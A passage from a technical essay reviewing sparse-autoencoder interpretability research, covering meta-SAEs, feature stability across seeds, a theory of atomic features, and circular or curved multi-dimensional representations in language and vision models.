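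The best-known example comes from *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post by Bart, Michael and Patrick. A latent active on references to Einstein broke down into science and scientists (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomical terms (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words starting with a capital E (0.19). If these six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, they account for about 37% of the latent's squared length, which is the sum of the squared values. The rest could be further components or a label for Einstein himself, like the one Bushnaq's critics wanted for elephants. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

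They then used the meta-latents to edit what GPT-2 small predicts about cities. The SAE had one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and replacing Tokyo's with Paris's changed every attribute they tested. They also tried removing some of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding some of Paris's. The table gives the log-probability of Tokyo's true attribute minus that of Paris's, so a negative number means the model now assigns the Paris answer a higher probability.

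| Attribute | No edit | Latents swapped | Selected meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Japan over France) | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Language (Japanese over French) | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Continent (Asia over Europe) | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Currency (yen over euro) | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

After one edit, the model gives Tokyo's language as French and its currency as the euro but still places the city in Japan. The details make this less convincing as evidence that the attributes can be controlled separately. The edit left Tokyo in Japan even though it removed the meta-latent for references to Japan. To move Tokyo to France but keep it in Asia, the researchers added a meta-latent for the letters "-us", and they have no satisfying explanation of why this works. They had searched through all combinations of Tokyo's and Paris's meta-latents, and the successful edits changed the currency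 alone, then the currency and language, then those two and the country, then everything. Gradually increasing a single adjustment from Tokyo towards Paris would produce the same nested pattern if the attributes changed in a fixed order. If the attributes were independent, one would also expect some edit to change only the language, or only the country.

A commenter on the post made the more basic objection that one might be able to train a smaller, somewhat lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary, if it could ignore some rare events or properties with little added error. If so, finding a decomposition would not show that the original latents were compounds. One of the researchers replied that the features of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was unsure whether such an SAE was possible or desirable.

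GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. In a space that size, the best four directions from a set of 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random direction. Training would raise this figure, but not to anywhere near the meta-SAE's 55%. The meta-SAE result therefore rules out a dictionary of unrelated directions, but not an ideal dictionary whose directions are related. There is no obvious reason for a network to store "Einstein" at right angles to "physicist". In Bushnaq's example, every animal direction breaks down completely into attributes, yet circuits still read each animal direction as a whole.

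Many of the meta-latents also closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Bart and colleagues replaced them with the nearest latents from smaller SAEs and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. So the meta-SAE mostly shows again that the latents of a small SAE can describe those of a large one. Whether the small SAE's latents are parts of the large SAE's latents or just a coarser description depends on what the network does with them.

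### Changing only the random seed

A canonical list would also have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other, once by comparing the encoders and once by comparing the dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

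Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the L1 penalty in the formula given earlier than for TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent values for each input and set the others to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to decompose the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

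Their results also fit another explanation. If the true list of features is far longer than any SAE's dictionary, each SAE could find a different part of it. Common features should then appear in every SAE and rare ones in only some. This partly matches what Paulo and Belrose found. The most frequently active latents had counterparts in all the other SAEs, and the least active had none. But many unmatched latents were active more often than the typical matched one, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

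Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single training run is largely enough to predict which latents will reappear in other runs. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64% of latents were stable with k = 64, about 56% with k = 128, and only about 3% with k = 256, partly because most latents in the k = 256 SAEs were never active.

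Their predictor used six statistics that are easy to compute, such as how often a latent is active and how strongly. Given one stable and one unstable latent at random, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone. The best single statistic was crowding, the average similarity of a latent's direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone ranked the stable latent higher 82% of the time. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m did almost as well on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters.

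Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable across runs than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. This could be because a latent in a crowded region always has some match nearby, so they compared when the matched latents were active. Best matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for second-best matches. The matches look genuine, although matching was probably easier because the runs all saw the data in the same order.

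Crowded latents are probably the easiest to break down, because directions that lie close together have components in common. If so, the latents that reappear most reliably include many that look like compounds. Every run uses the same penalty, so if a "blue square" latent reduces the number of latents needed in one run, it will do the same in the next. Agreement between seeds is therefore poor evidence that a latent is indivisible.

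### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn the belief in a true list into a mathematical theory, and argue that splitting and disagreement between SAEs are what the theory should lead us to expect. They start from the linear representation hypothesis. If $f(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$, they postulate that

$$f(x)=z_1(x)\,a_1+z_2(x)\,a_2+\dots+z_M(x)\,a_M,$$

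where the $a_i$ are fixed directions of length 1, called atoms, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of atom $i$ in the text. Strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any text. The directions must also be different enough for the strengths to be recoverable. In formal terms, $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for some positive constant γ and every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where $A$ is the matrix of atoms. The number is $2K$ because the difference between two lists with $K$ nonzero entries can have that many. If two such lists gave the same activation, their difference would give zero, and the condition allows this only if the lists are the same.

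Peng and colleagues then prove a uniqueness theorem and check it with the proof assistant Lean. No other dictionary of the same form can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. One with fewer than $M$ directions must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ is the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem does not cover larger dictionaries that use $K$ or more active features.

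The theorem depends on a condition called richness, which requires that every set of $K$ atoms occur together in some text and that their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of lines, planes or other smaller subspaces contains all the combinations. The proof uses this to show that, for each set of $K$ atoms, the rival dictionary must contain a set of directions that spans the same space. Two sets that share only one atom overlap only along that atom's direction, so a rival dictionary of the same size must also contain that direction.

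The coloured shapes show what happens without richness. If "blue" and "square" are each either absent or present at strength 1, their only combination is (1, 1), which lies on a single line, so one "blue square" latent can cover it. The nine-latent dictionary is then sparser than the six atoms, with one active feature per input instead of two. If the strengths varied independently, a single direction couldn't represent both 0.5 blue + 2 square and 2 blue + 0.5 square. No finite collection of texts is rich when $K$ is at least 2, because a finite number of lines can always cover a finite number of points. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, and its relevance in practice depends on how freely features combine in real text.

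Real SAEs are also too small and only approximate. The recovery principle, the theory's central result, says what they should find anyway. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. If an SAE with $m$ latents comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, and allows the right number of active latents, it recovers every atom for which

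$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The atoms must also meet a regularity condition, which includes that any two of them sometimes appear apart. A larger SAE leaves out less, so $T(m)$ falls and the list of recovered atoms grows from the most common downwards.

If dictionary features are indivisible, many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Large enough SAEs should also recover both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them, so a broad feature that disappears through splitting should reappear as SAEs get larger.

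### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

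In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. The researchers also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed, so the effect of size can be compared with the effect of chance.

| Latents in the Gemini SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
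|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, nearly half of the directions disappear when only the seed changes, and few more disappear in larger SAEs. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that large SAEs differ greatly between seeds, and shows that a stable core of features can exist despite those differences. In the larger SAEs, the core consists mostly of the more common features, as the theory predicts.

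To test the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different parts of the data, such as the data sets built from Wikipedia and those that weren't. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. The baseline was principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, each at right angles to the others. At most 15% of these matched, with a median of 1%, so similar data alone don't guarantee similar directions. But principal components are a weak baseline because they depend on which features tend to occur together, and that changes from one data set to another.

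For the third prediction they used three hierarchies: the first one and two letters of English words, continents and countries for about 69,000 places, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category they picked the best single latent using half of the examples and scored it on the other half, combining how many members it caught with how few non-members it included. Average scores at every level of all three hierarchies were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some improvement was likely because a larger SAE offers more candidates. The improvement in the broad categories is more informative, because strict splitting would have lowered their scores.

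### Molecules and the choice of sparsity

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by supposing that small SAEs learn "molecules", directions that add several atoms together. In a simple example, the atoms pet, cat and dog are at right angles to each other, and texts about pets have the activation pet + cat or pet + dog equally often. If the SAE has only one latent for these texts, the best direction is (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6, and the latent is active on both kinds of text. With two latents, the best directions are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2, and neither latent is active on all the pet texts. With three, the SAE can represent pet, cat and dog separately, and the pet latent is active on all of them. But this last dictionary needs two active latents per text, so if the sparsity setting allows only one, the SAE will keep its molecules however large it gets.

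Something similar happened with words beginning with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. At 512 latents, one latent caught at least 88% of the words in each of four groups: "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as" words. At 2,048, the best latent for "a" still caught all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the others. At 131,072, it caught at least 93% in every group. However, the small SAEs allowed 32 active latents and the largest allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 at every size, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly come from too tight a sparsity limit. This result supports their explanation, but it also means that the return of the parent latent, their most surprising prediction, appeared only when they changed the sparsity along with the size.

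The molecules also show that a threshold of 0.7 is lenient. The family latent's direction, (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6, has a cosine similarity of 3/√12, or about 0.87, with (pet + cat)/√2 and 2/√6, or about 0.82, with the pure pet atom. The family latent therefore counts as matched at every size, even though no latent in the middle dictionary is active on all pets. Its similarity to a parent-child molecule stays above 0.707 for any number of equally common children, so this kind of splitting always passes. Comparing when latents are active is stricter, because the correlation between the family latent and a parent-child molecule is at most about 0.58 with three or more equally common children. The 60% to 66% of features that persist on that measure are better evidence for the theory than the 70% of directions.

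### Two dictionaries for one parent and child

The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply where a child feature occurs only together with its parent, because the child never appears without it. Peng and colleagues prove a separate recovery theorem for this case, which covers only when each feature is active. An identity shows why it can't cover directions or strengths as well. Let the parent be $p=(1,0)$ and the child $c=(0,1)$, and take a text with 2 units of the parent and 3 of the child. Then

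$$2p+3c=5p+3(c-p)=(2,\ 3).$$

One dictionary contains $p$ and $c$, and the other contains $p$ and $c-p$. (Scaling $c-p$ to length 1 would multiply its strength by √2 and change nothing else.) On a text with the parent alone, both dictionaries use only $p$. On a text with both parent and child, each uses its two latents. Corresponding latents are therefore active on the same inputs, and the two dictionaries rebuild the same activations and are equally sparse. Replacing the child direction with $c-\lambda p$ and adding λ times the child's strength to the parent's gives the same result for any λ ≥ 0.

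The two dictionaries assign different strengths to the parent. A text's activation of $4p+c$ can also be written as $5p+(c-p)$. The dictionary with $p$ and $c$ gives the parent a strength of 4 in this text and 2 in the earlier one, while the dictionary with $p$ and $c-p$ gives it a strength of 5 in both. To obtain these values, a circuit would have to read along (1, 0) for the first dictionary and (1, 1) for the second. Removing the child also gives different results. Subtracting $3c$ from (2, 3) leaves (2, 0), but subtracting $3(c-p)$ leaves (5, 0). Weights or interventions can therefore separate the two dictionaries, even though activations alone cannot.

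Absorption is the same construction with a negative λ. If parent and child both have strength 3, then $3p+3c=0p+3(p+c)$, so the parent's strength becomes 0. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. For the text with 2 units of the parent and 3 of the child, the parent's strength would then be −1, which the postulate doesn't allow. Their assumption is reasonable for topics, which a text can discuss to different degrees, but harder to justify for a property like beginning with L, which a word either has or doesn't have.

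### What would have refuted the theory

If every latent in the small SAEs had broken up in the larger ones, or SAEs trained on different texts had shared nothing, few people would have taken the atomic theory seriously. The theory could have been discredited in this way, and it did better than the view that larger SAEs only ever split features into finer ones. But such results wouldn't have strictly disproved the theorems. The recovery principle contains an unknown constant, and the true number of atoms and the right sparsity are also unknown, so someone could always have blamed a failure on an SAE that was too small or too sparse.

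The theory doesn't predict the amount of overlap either. If the frequencies of the atoms follow a power law with exponent 2, for example, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. Simulations with known atoms give a better estimate. In one with 4,096 atoms and the correct sparsity setting, 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation at a threshold of 0.8. For the embedding models, the figure was 60% to 66% with 4,096-latent SAEs, even at the easier threshold of 0.7. The difference could come from an incorrect sparsity setting, noise, or a part of the activations that isn't made of atoms, but the theory doesn't predict how much each contributes.

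Another possible explanation is that the structure is in the text rather than the network. An untrained model could give each word a random direction and represent a text as the sum of its words' directions. Short texts contain few distinct words out of a large vocabulary, so these sums would fit the postulate well, with words as the atoms. SAEs of every size trained on the sums should find the most common words, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the words common in both. This model should therefore pass the first two tests, although it only adds directions. Principal components would probably still do badly on the sums, so that baseline doesn't rule out this explanation.

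The hierarchies of places and species are harder to explain this way. Adding up the letters or words in a city's name doesn't reveal which country it is in, so the embedding model must have learned this during training. The researchers had to embed each city inside a question, such as what continent it is in, because otherwise no SAE could reliably detect the continent. These results show that the embedding contains the information and that one latent can detect it, but not that "Europe" is an indivisible unit of the computation that produced the embedding.

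The fourth prediction in *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the theory, is that SAEs trained on different embedding models should share features. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs had about 11,000 matching features at a correlation of 0.7, or 8% of the total, and 27,000 at 0.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may be built from the same atoms. But both SAEs processed embeddings of the same texts, so patterns in those texts could also produce the matches. Running all the tests on an untrained network would show how much of the theory's success depends on training.

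Even a clear result there would not settle how to describe the parent and child. An embedding is the last thing an embedding model computes, so no later circuits use it. Nothing inside the model therefore gives a reason to prefer $c$ over $c-p$. Peng and colleagues name the activations inside language models as the natural next place to test the theory. Later layers do use those features, so a researcher could check which of the two parent strengths, 2 or 5, a circuit receives.

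## Single directions or curved, many-dimensional features

The atomic theory assumes that each feature has one fixed direction and varies only in strength. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that much of the field relied on a stronger assumption that hardly anyone had written down. He called it the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and it combines three claims: networks represent their variables along directions, each direction has one meaning that people can understand, and the whole computation breaks down into operations on these variables. The last claim matters for safety because some researchers have proposed vetting a model by checking whether each of its features is safe, which would miss anything the catalogue leaves out.

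Some of these claims could be true and others false. Smith thought there was good evidence that networks store many variables along directions, but this doesn't show that they store all of them that way. He also described a program that repeats a step several times and counts the repetitions. A network could keep such a counter along a direction, but someone who looked at the texts that activate it would struggle to say what it meant, because nothing in the text corresponds to it. A network could also store a variable with a clear meaning in a format more complicated than a direction.

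### What would count against the hypothesis

One commenter on Smith's post doubted that anyone could test this. If an SAE produces thousands of latents that nobody can describe, the commenter thought existing techniques could not show whether the network doesn't store its variables along directions or does, but with variables that people can't understand. The same person had found that many concepts steer a model poorly and took this as weak evidence against linear directions. But by the commenter's own argument, those may be concepts that people use and the network doesn't.

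Another reader asked what experiment could separate the two possibilities even in principle. In a further reply, a commenter said researchers first need a definition of "feature" that doesn't depend on human interpretation. Smith answered that a structure that clearly has a function in the algorithm, but doesn't fit the model of separate directions, would count strongly against the hypothesis. He accepted that a defender could still save the hypothesis by adding enough assumptions or making the definition of a feature vaguer.

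A reader then suggested that the MLPs of a language model, the layers that apply a nonlinear function to thousands of neurons, were obvious examples of such a structure. Smith agreed that this was the natural reading. But in the picture Elhage and colleagues proposed, an MLP approximately manipulates feature directions, and whatever doesn't fit acts as noise. One can at least test whether it is noise, because deleting noise shouldn't make the model's predictions much worse.

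In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have said outright that the hypothesis was wrong. He now considers it fatally flawed because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. This objection counts only against the claim that the directions have readable meanings. Smith finds a version without that claim easier to defend, though he is sceptical of that too. He also thinks the field has largely moved on and now uses SAEs to explore models rather than to list their true variables.

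### A test for features with several dimensions

The counterexample that Smith offered in the discussion came from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Anything that lies in a plane can be written with two coordinates, so they needed a rule for when two coordinates belong to one feature. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the coordinates, it meets either of two conditions:

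- It is separable, meaning that it splits into two statistically independent parts. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- It is a mixture, meaning that some of the inputs lie entirely in a lower-dimensional part that the other inputs never enter. This happens if each breed of dog has its own axis and a text mentions one breed.

A circle meets neither condition. The coordinates of a point on it, $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$, are not independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, and must be 1 or −1 when the first is 0. Rotating the circle doesn't change it, so rotation can't make the coordinates independent. No straight line contains more than two of the circle's points, so no one-dimensional part can be split off.

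Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no test, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the coordinates (how much knowing one helps predict the other), minimized over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

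Engels et al. grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on the combined scores. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and don't know whether few exist or their method misses them.

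Seven exact points would fail the strict definition, because a line through two of them splits off two sevenths of the inputs. It therefore matters whether any activations lie between the points for the days. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations in a late layer moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively.

### Moving a model around the week

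To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

For the intervention, they fitted a circle to the activations on the word for the day, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score (logit) was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's, which makes the new answer about 13 times as likely. With the plane that the SAE directions had picked out, the difference was 2.01, or a factor of about 7.5. But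 the SAE plane was more robust. Applied two layers earlier, it still gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect there.

They then placed the activation at points across the plane, inside and outside the circle, and recorded the model's answer. The answer depended on the angle, and they concluded that the model treats the circle as one two-dimensional representation. However, seven separate directions would produce the same pattern. Suppose each day has a circuit that measures the activation along its own direction $\theta_i$, and the circuit with the highest reading determines the answer. At distance $r$ from the centre and angle $\theta$, circuit $i$'s reading is $r\cos(\theta-\theta_i)$, which is highest for the day closest in angle, whatever the distance, so each answer's region is a wedge under either interpretation.

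*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the starting day or month around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. The circle is present at the word "August", but at the end of the question, where the model does the addition, no circle for the answer appears reliably until layers 22 to 25. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, so it has computed the answer several layers before that circle appears.

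Copying part of the layer-18 activation from one question to another confirmed this. When the copied part came from the prompt "6+8=", questions about months tended to produce "February". In the other direction, a question about six months after August made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114. Copies in this direction gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so at layer 18 the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year.

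Feucht and colleagues traced the addition mainly to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in that MLP instead left it at 86%. The 28 neurons also write the sum onto circles, but with periods such as 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. Features with several dimensions are therefore still involved, but not the ones we would expect from the circle of months. The models in the earlier experiments may work differently, but those experiments show only that later layers take the day or month from the circle, not what they do with it.

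### Describing a circle with single directions

Someone who prefers single directions can still describe any circle exactly, using two perpendicular directions. But neither direction has a meaning of its own, and any other perpendicular pair in the same plane works equally well. Describing the circle this way therefore means giving up the claim that each direction has one meaning.

Using one direction per day preserves each day's meaning, but "very late on Monday" falls between two directions. If only one latent can be active at a time, a point halfway between two neighbouring days leaves an error of $\sin^2(\pi/7)$, or about 19% of its squared length. Getting the worst error below 1% takes 32 evenly spaced latents. If two latents can be active at once, the error disappears, and three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reproduce every point on the circle without negative values. The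 list of days also doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday unless it includes the angles between the directions, and with those angles it describes the circle.

The circle is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that activations are sums of directions. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this by presenting their own hypothesis, in which activations are sums of irreducible features, as a stricter version of the one-dimensional hypothesis. A circle is a problem only for versions of the claim that also require the directions to be independent of each other or to have separate meanings.

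### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, gives both kinds of description of how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. To break lines correctly, it has to count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

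In the first description, ten latents from a large dictionary represent the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. The ranges get wider as the count grows. In the second description, the count is a position on a curve. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and the averages formed a twisting curve. The ten latents alone reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

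A single straight direction seems to describe the count well, since a linear probe explains 98.5% of its variance. But the model would find it hard to compare the count with the line width that way. An attention head, the component that compares one position in the text with another, multiplies the two representations. If the count is a number $c$ and the width a number $w$, their product keeps rising with $c$ and has no peak near the end of the line. If both are angles on a circle, the head can turn the count forward by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ before comparing them, which gives

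$$\cos(c+\varepsilon-w).$$

This is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ is left. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves, which are more complicated than circles. Each of these heads turns the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width at a small offset, whatever the width.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six dimensions. Removing them seriously harmed its predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing their values with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. But the ten latents reproduce almost the same values, so the two descriptions predict nearly the same results for these experiments. Their predictions could differ only about the kinks, which are part of the reconstruction error.

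Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual, and say that a description that stops at the latents is longer than it needs to be, which they call a "complexity tax". If ten latents represented the count and ten the line width, fully describing one head that compares them would take a table of a hundred interactions. The curve replaces that table with one rule, a rotation by a fixed offset.

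The two descriptions can't contradict each other as long as the table is complete, because both come from the same weights. But the curve constrains entries that nobody has measured yet more than the list of separate latents does. It requires the offset at a width of 60 to match the offset at 120, which the list does not, so a mismatch would count against the curve. The geometry also led the researchers to a correct prediction. After finding one of these heads, they reasoned that there had to be others, because a single head's output is almost one-dimensional. The first head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and they then found heads with different offsets that separate such cases.

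Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, although some latents split further according to line width. They suspect that the start of the line anchors these divisions. If so, a closed curve, which has no start, should be divided at different places in different training runs.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the experiment on openly available models and also reports SAE latents that are active over a limited range of positions. The automatically generated descriptions of these latents often left out their role in counting, which is a practical drawback of examining latents one at a time.

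### Measurements that separate the two views

The directions in a list can be unrelated features or points along a curve. The table gives the predictions for each interpretation.

| Measurement | Unrelated directions | A curve, or directions arranged along one |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with enough latents | Good | Good |
| Steering halfway from Monday to Wednesday | Monday and Wednesday both gain support, Tuesday doesn't | Tuesday gains the most |
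| Latents for distant values | Can be active together | Not active together for a single value |
| Weights that read the latents | Need not follow a pattern | Follow one rule along the whole curve |

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without capturing curved features compactly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call curved, low-dimensional shapes like these "manifolds", and say that an SAE captures one if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. They tested five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions, and the latents covered overlapping stretches of it.

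This could also explain why SAEs with different random seeds disagree, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. The stable ranges in the line-counting study are harder to explain this way, unless something fixes the divisions there that most curves lack. Most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of a year and others for the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 is active once every ten years, so it doesn't cover a stretch of a curve. Over a century, the last digit and the decade are independent, so if the model stores them in separate subspaces, years are a reducible feature by the definition of Engels and colleagues.

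Bhalla and colleagues also found that cosine similarity, which the search for circles had used, failed to group the latents for colours, days and temperatures correctly. Methods based on which latents are active together did better. The comparison was small, with three latents for each concept, but it shows that comparing only the latents' directions can miss a curve that is visible in their activity.

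### Dictionaries made of blocks

If concepts occupy several dimensions, a dictionary could contain small groups of directions instead of single ones. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train such dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers. For each input, the dictionary selects a few blocks, but the activation can take any position within a selected block. With blocks of size one, the result is an ordinary SAE.

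In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tried this method on artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes. The matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, against 53% for an SAE, even though they let the SAE combine as many of its best directions as a block contains. But the data matched the method's assumptions, so the test shows that blocks recover such shapes where they exist and doesn't show whether real networks contain them.

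On real activations from the image model DINOv3, reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so Fel and colleagues conclude that reconstruction can't rank the methods. Giving both methods the same budget doesn't solve this. An SAE with as many directions in total as the block dictionary, and as many allowed to be active at once, can reproduce any reconstruction the blocks produce, provided its latents can take negative values. It can also combine single directions from different blocks without using each whole block. The best possible SAE therefore reconstructs at least as well as the blocks, and if the blocks did better in practice, that would only show that they were easier to train. Fel and colleagues instead compared description lengths, which favoured blocks of two to four dimensions.

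They also measured how many dimensions each block uses by its stable rank, which is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a circle. The average levelled off at about 3, even when blocks could have up to 16 dimensions. They infer that most visual concepts in this model have two to four dimensions. But a block that only combines several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together, like "French" and "elephants" in the earlier example, would also have a stable rank above 1. Testing the contents of each block for separability would show how often this happens.

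Researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each detect curves at a particular angle, and later found SAE latents for the angles in between. A single block covered all the angles. As a curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variance in the block followed a pattern that cycled once, 18% one that cycled twice and 12% one that cycled three times. The pattern that cycled twice would explain why some of the known neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE latents are an artefact of the method. That goes a little too far, because the neurons are part of the network, and each applies its own threshold to a narrow range of angles. The network therefore does compute many separate numbers at this layer, and they vary together along a curve in activation space.

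### Steering along a curve

Steering experiments can help distinguish whether a model represents the days of the week as unrelated directions or as points on a curve. If Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday had perpendicular directions of length 1, an activation halfway between Monday and Wednesday would have a projection of 0.5 on each of them and 0 on Tuesday. If the seven days were instead evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the halfway point would lie in Tuesday's direction, with a projection of 0.62 on Tuesday and 0.39 on each of the other two. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation's length would fall to 0.22, whereas it would stay at 1 along the circle. The circular interpretation therefore predicts that steering along the circle will work better than steering in a straight line, and that the advantage will grow with the distance between the days.

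Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama between the average activations for different values of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a network's output probabilities change smoothly along any path through its activations. Intermediate answers that appear in the right order, such as "mild" between cold and hot, are stronger evidence. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that steering with a single latent often fails because it pushes the activation off the curve.

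Fel and colleagues set the values of one block in the image generator SDXL to points that the model's own activations occupy. Moving through a block for pretzels changed how the generated pretzel was twisted, and other blocks changed the shape of a hat or the pattern in a cup of coffee. This shows that the region contains varied and usable values. But setting several SAE latents together could produce the same activation, and the model would then draw the same picture, because it receives only the activation and not the dictionary used to build it.

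## Rival algorithms for arithmetic in small networks

Steering experiments on a large model cover a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. A network that only adds two numbers below 113 has just 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run all of them and inspect every weight. If evidence can settle disputes between interpretations, it should be able to do so in these networks, yet researchers have given three successive accounts of a single layer in them.

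The task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a twelve-hour clock add with modulus 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

### Adding by rotation

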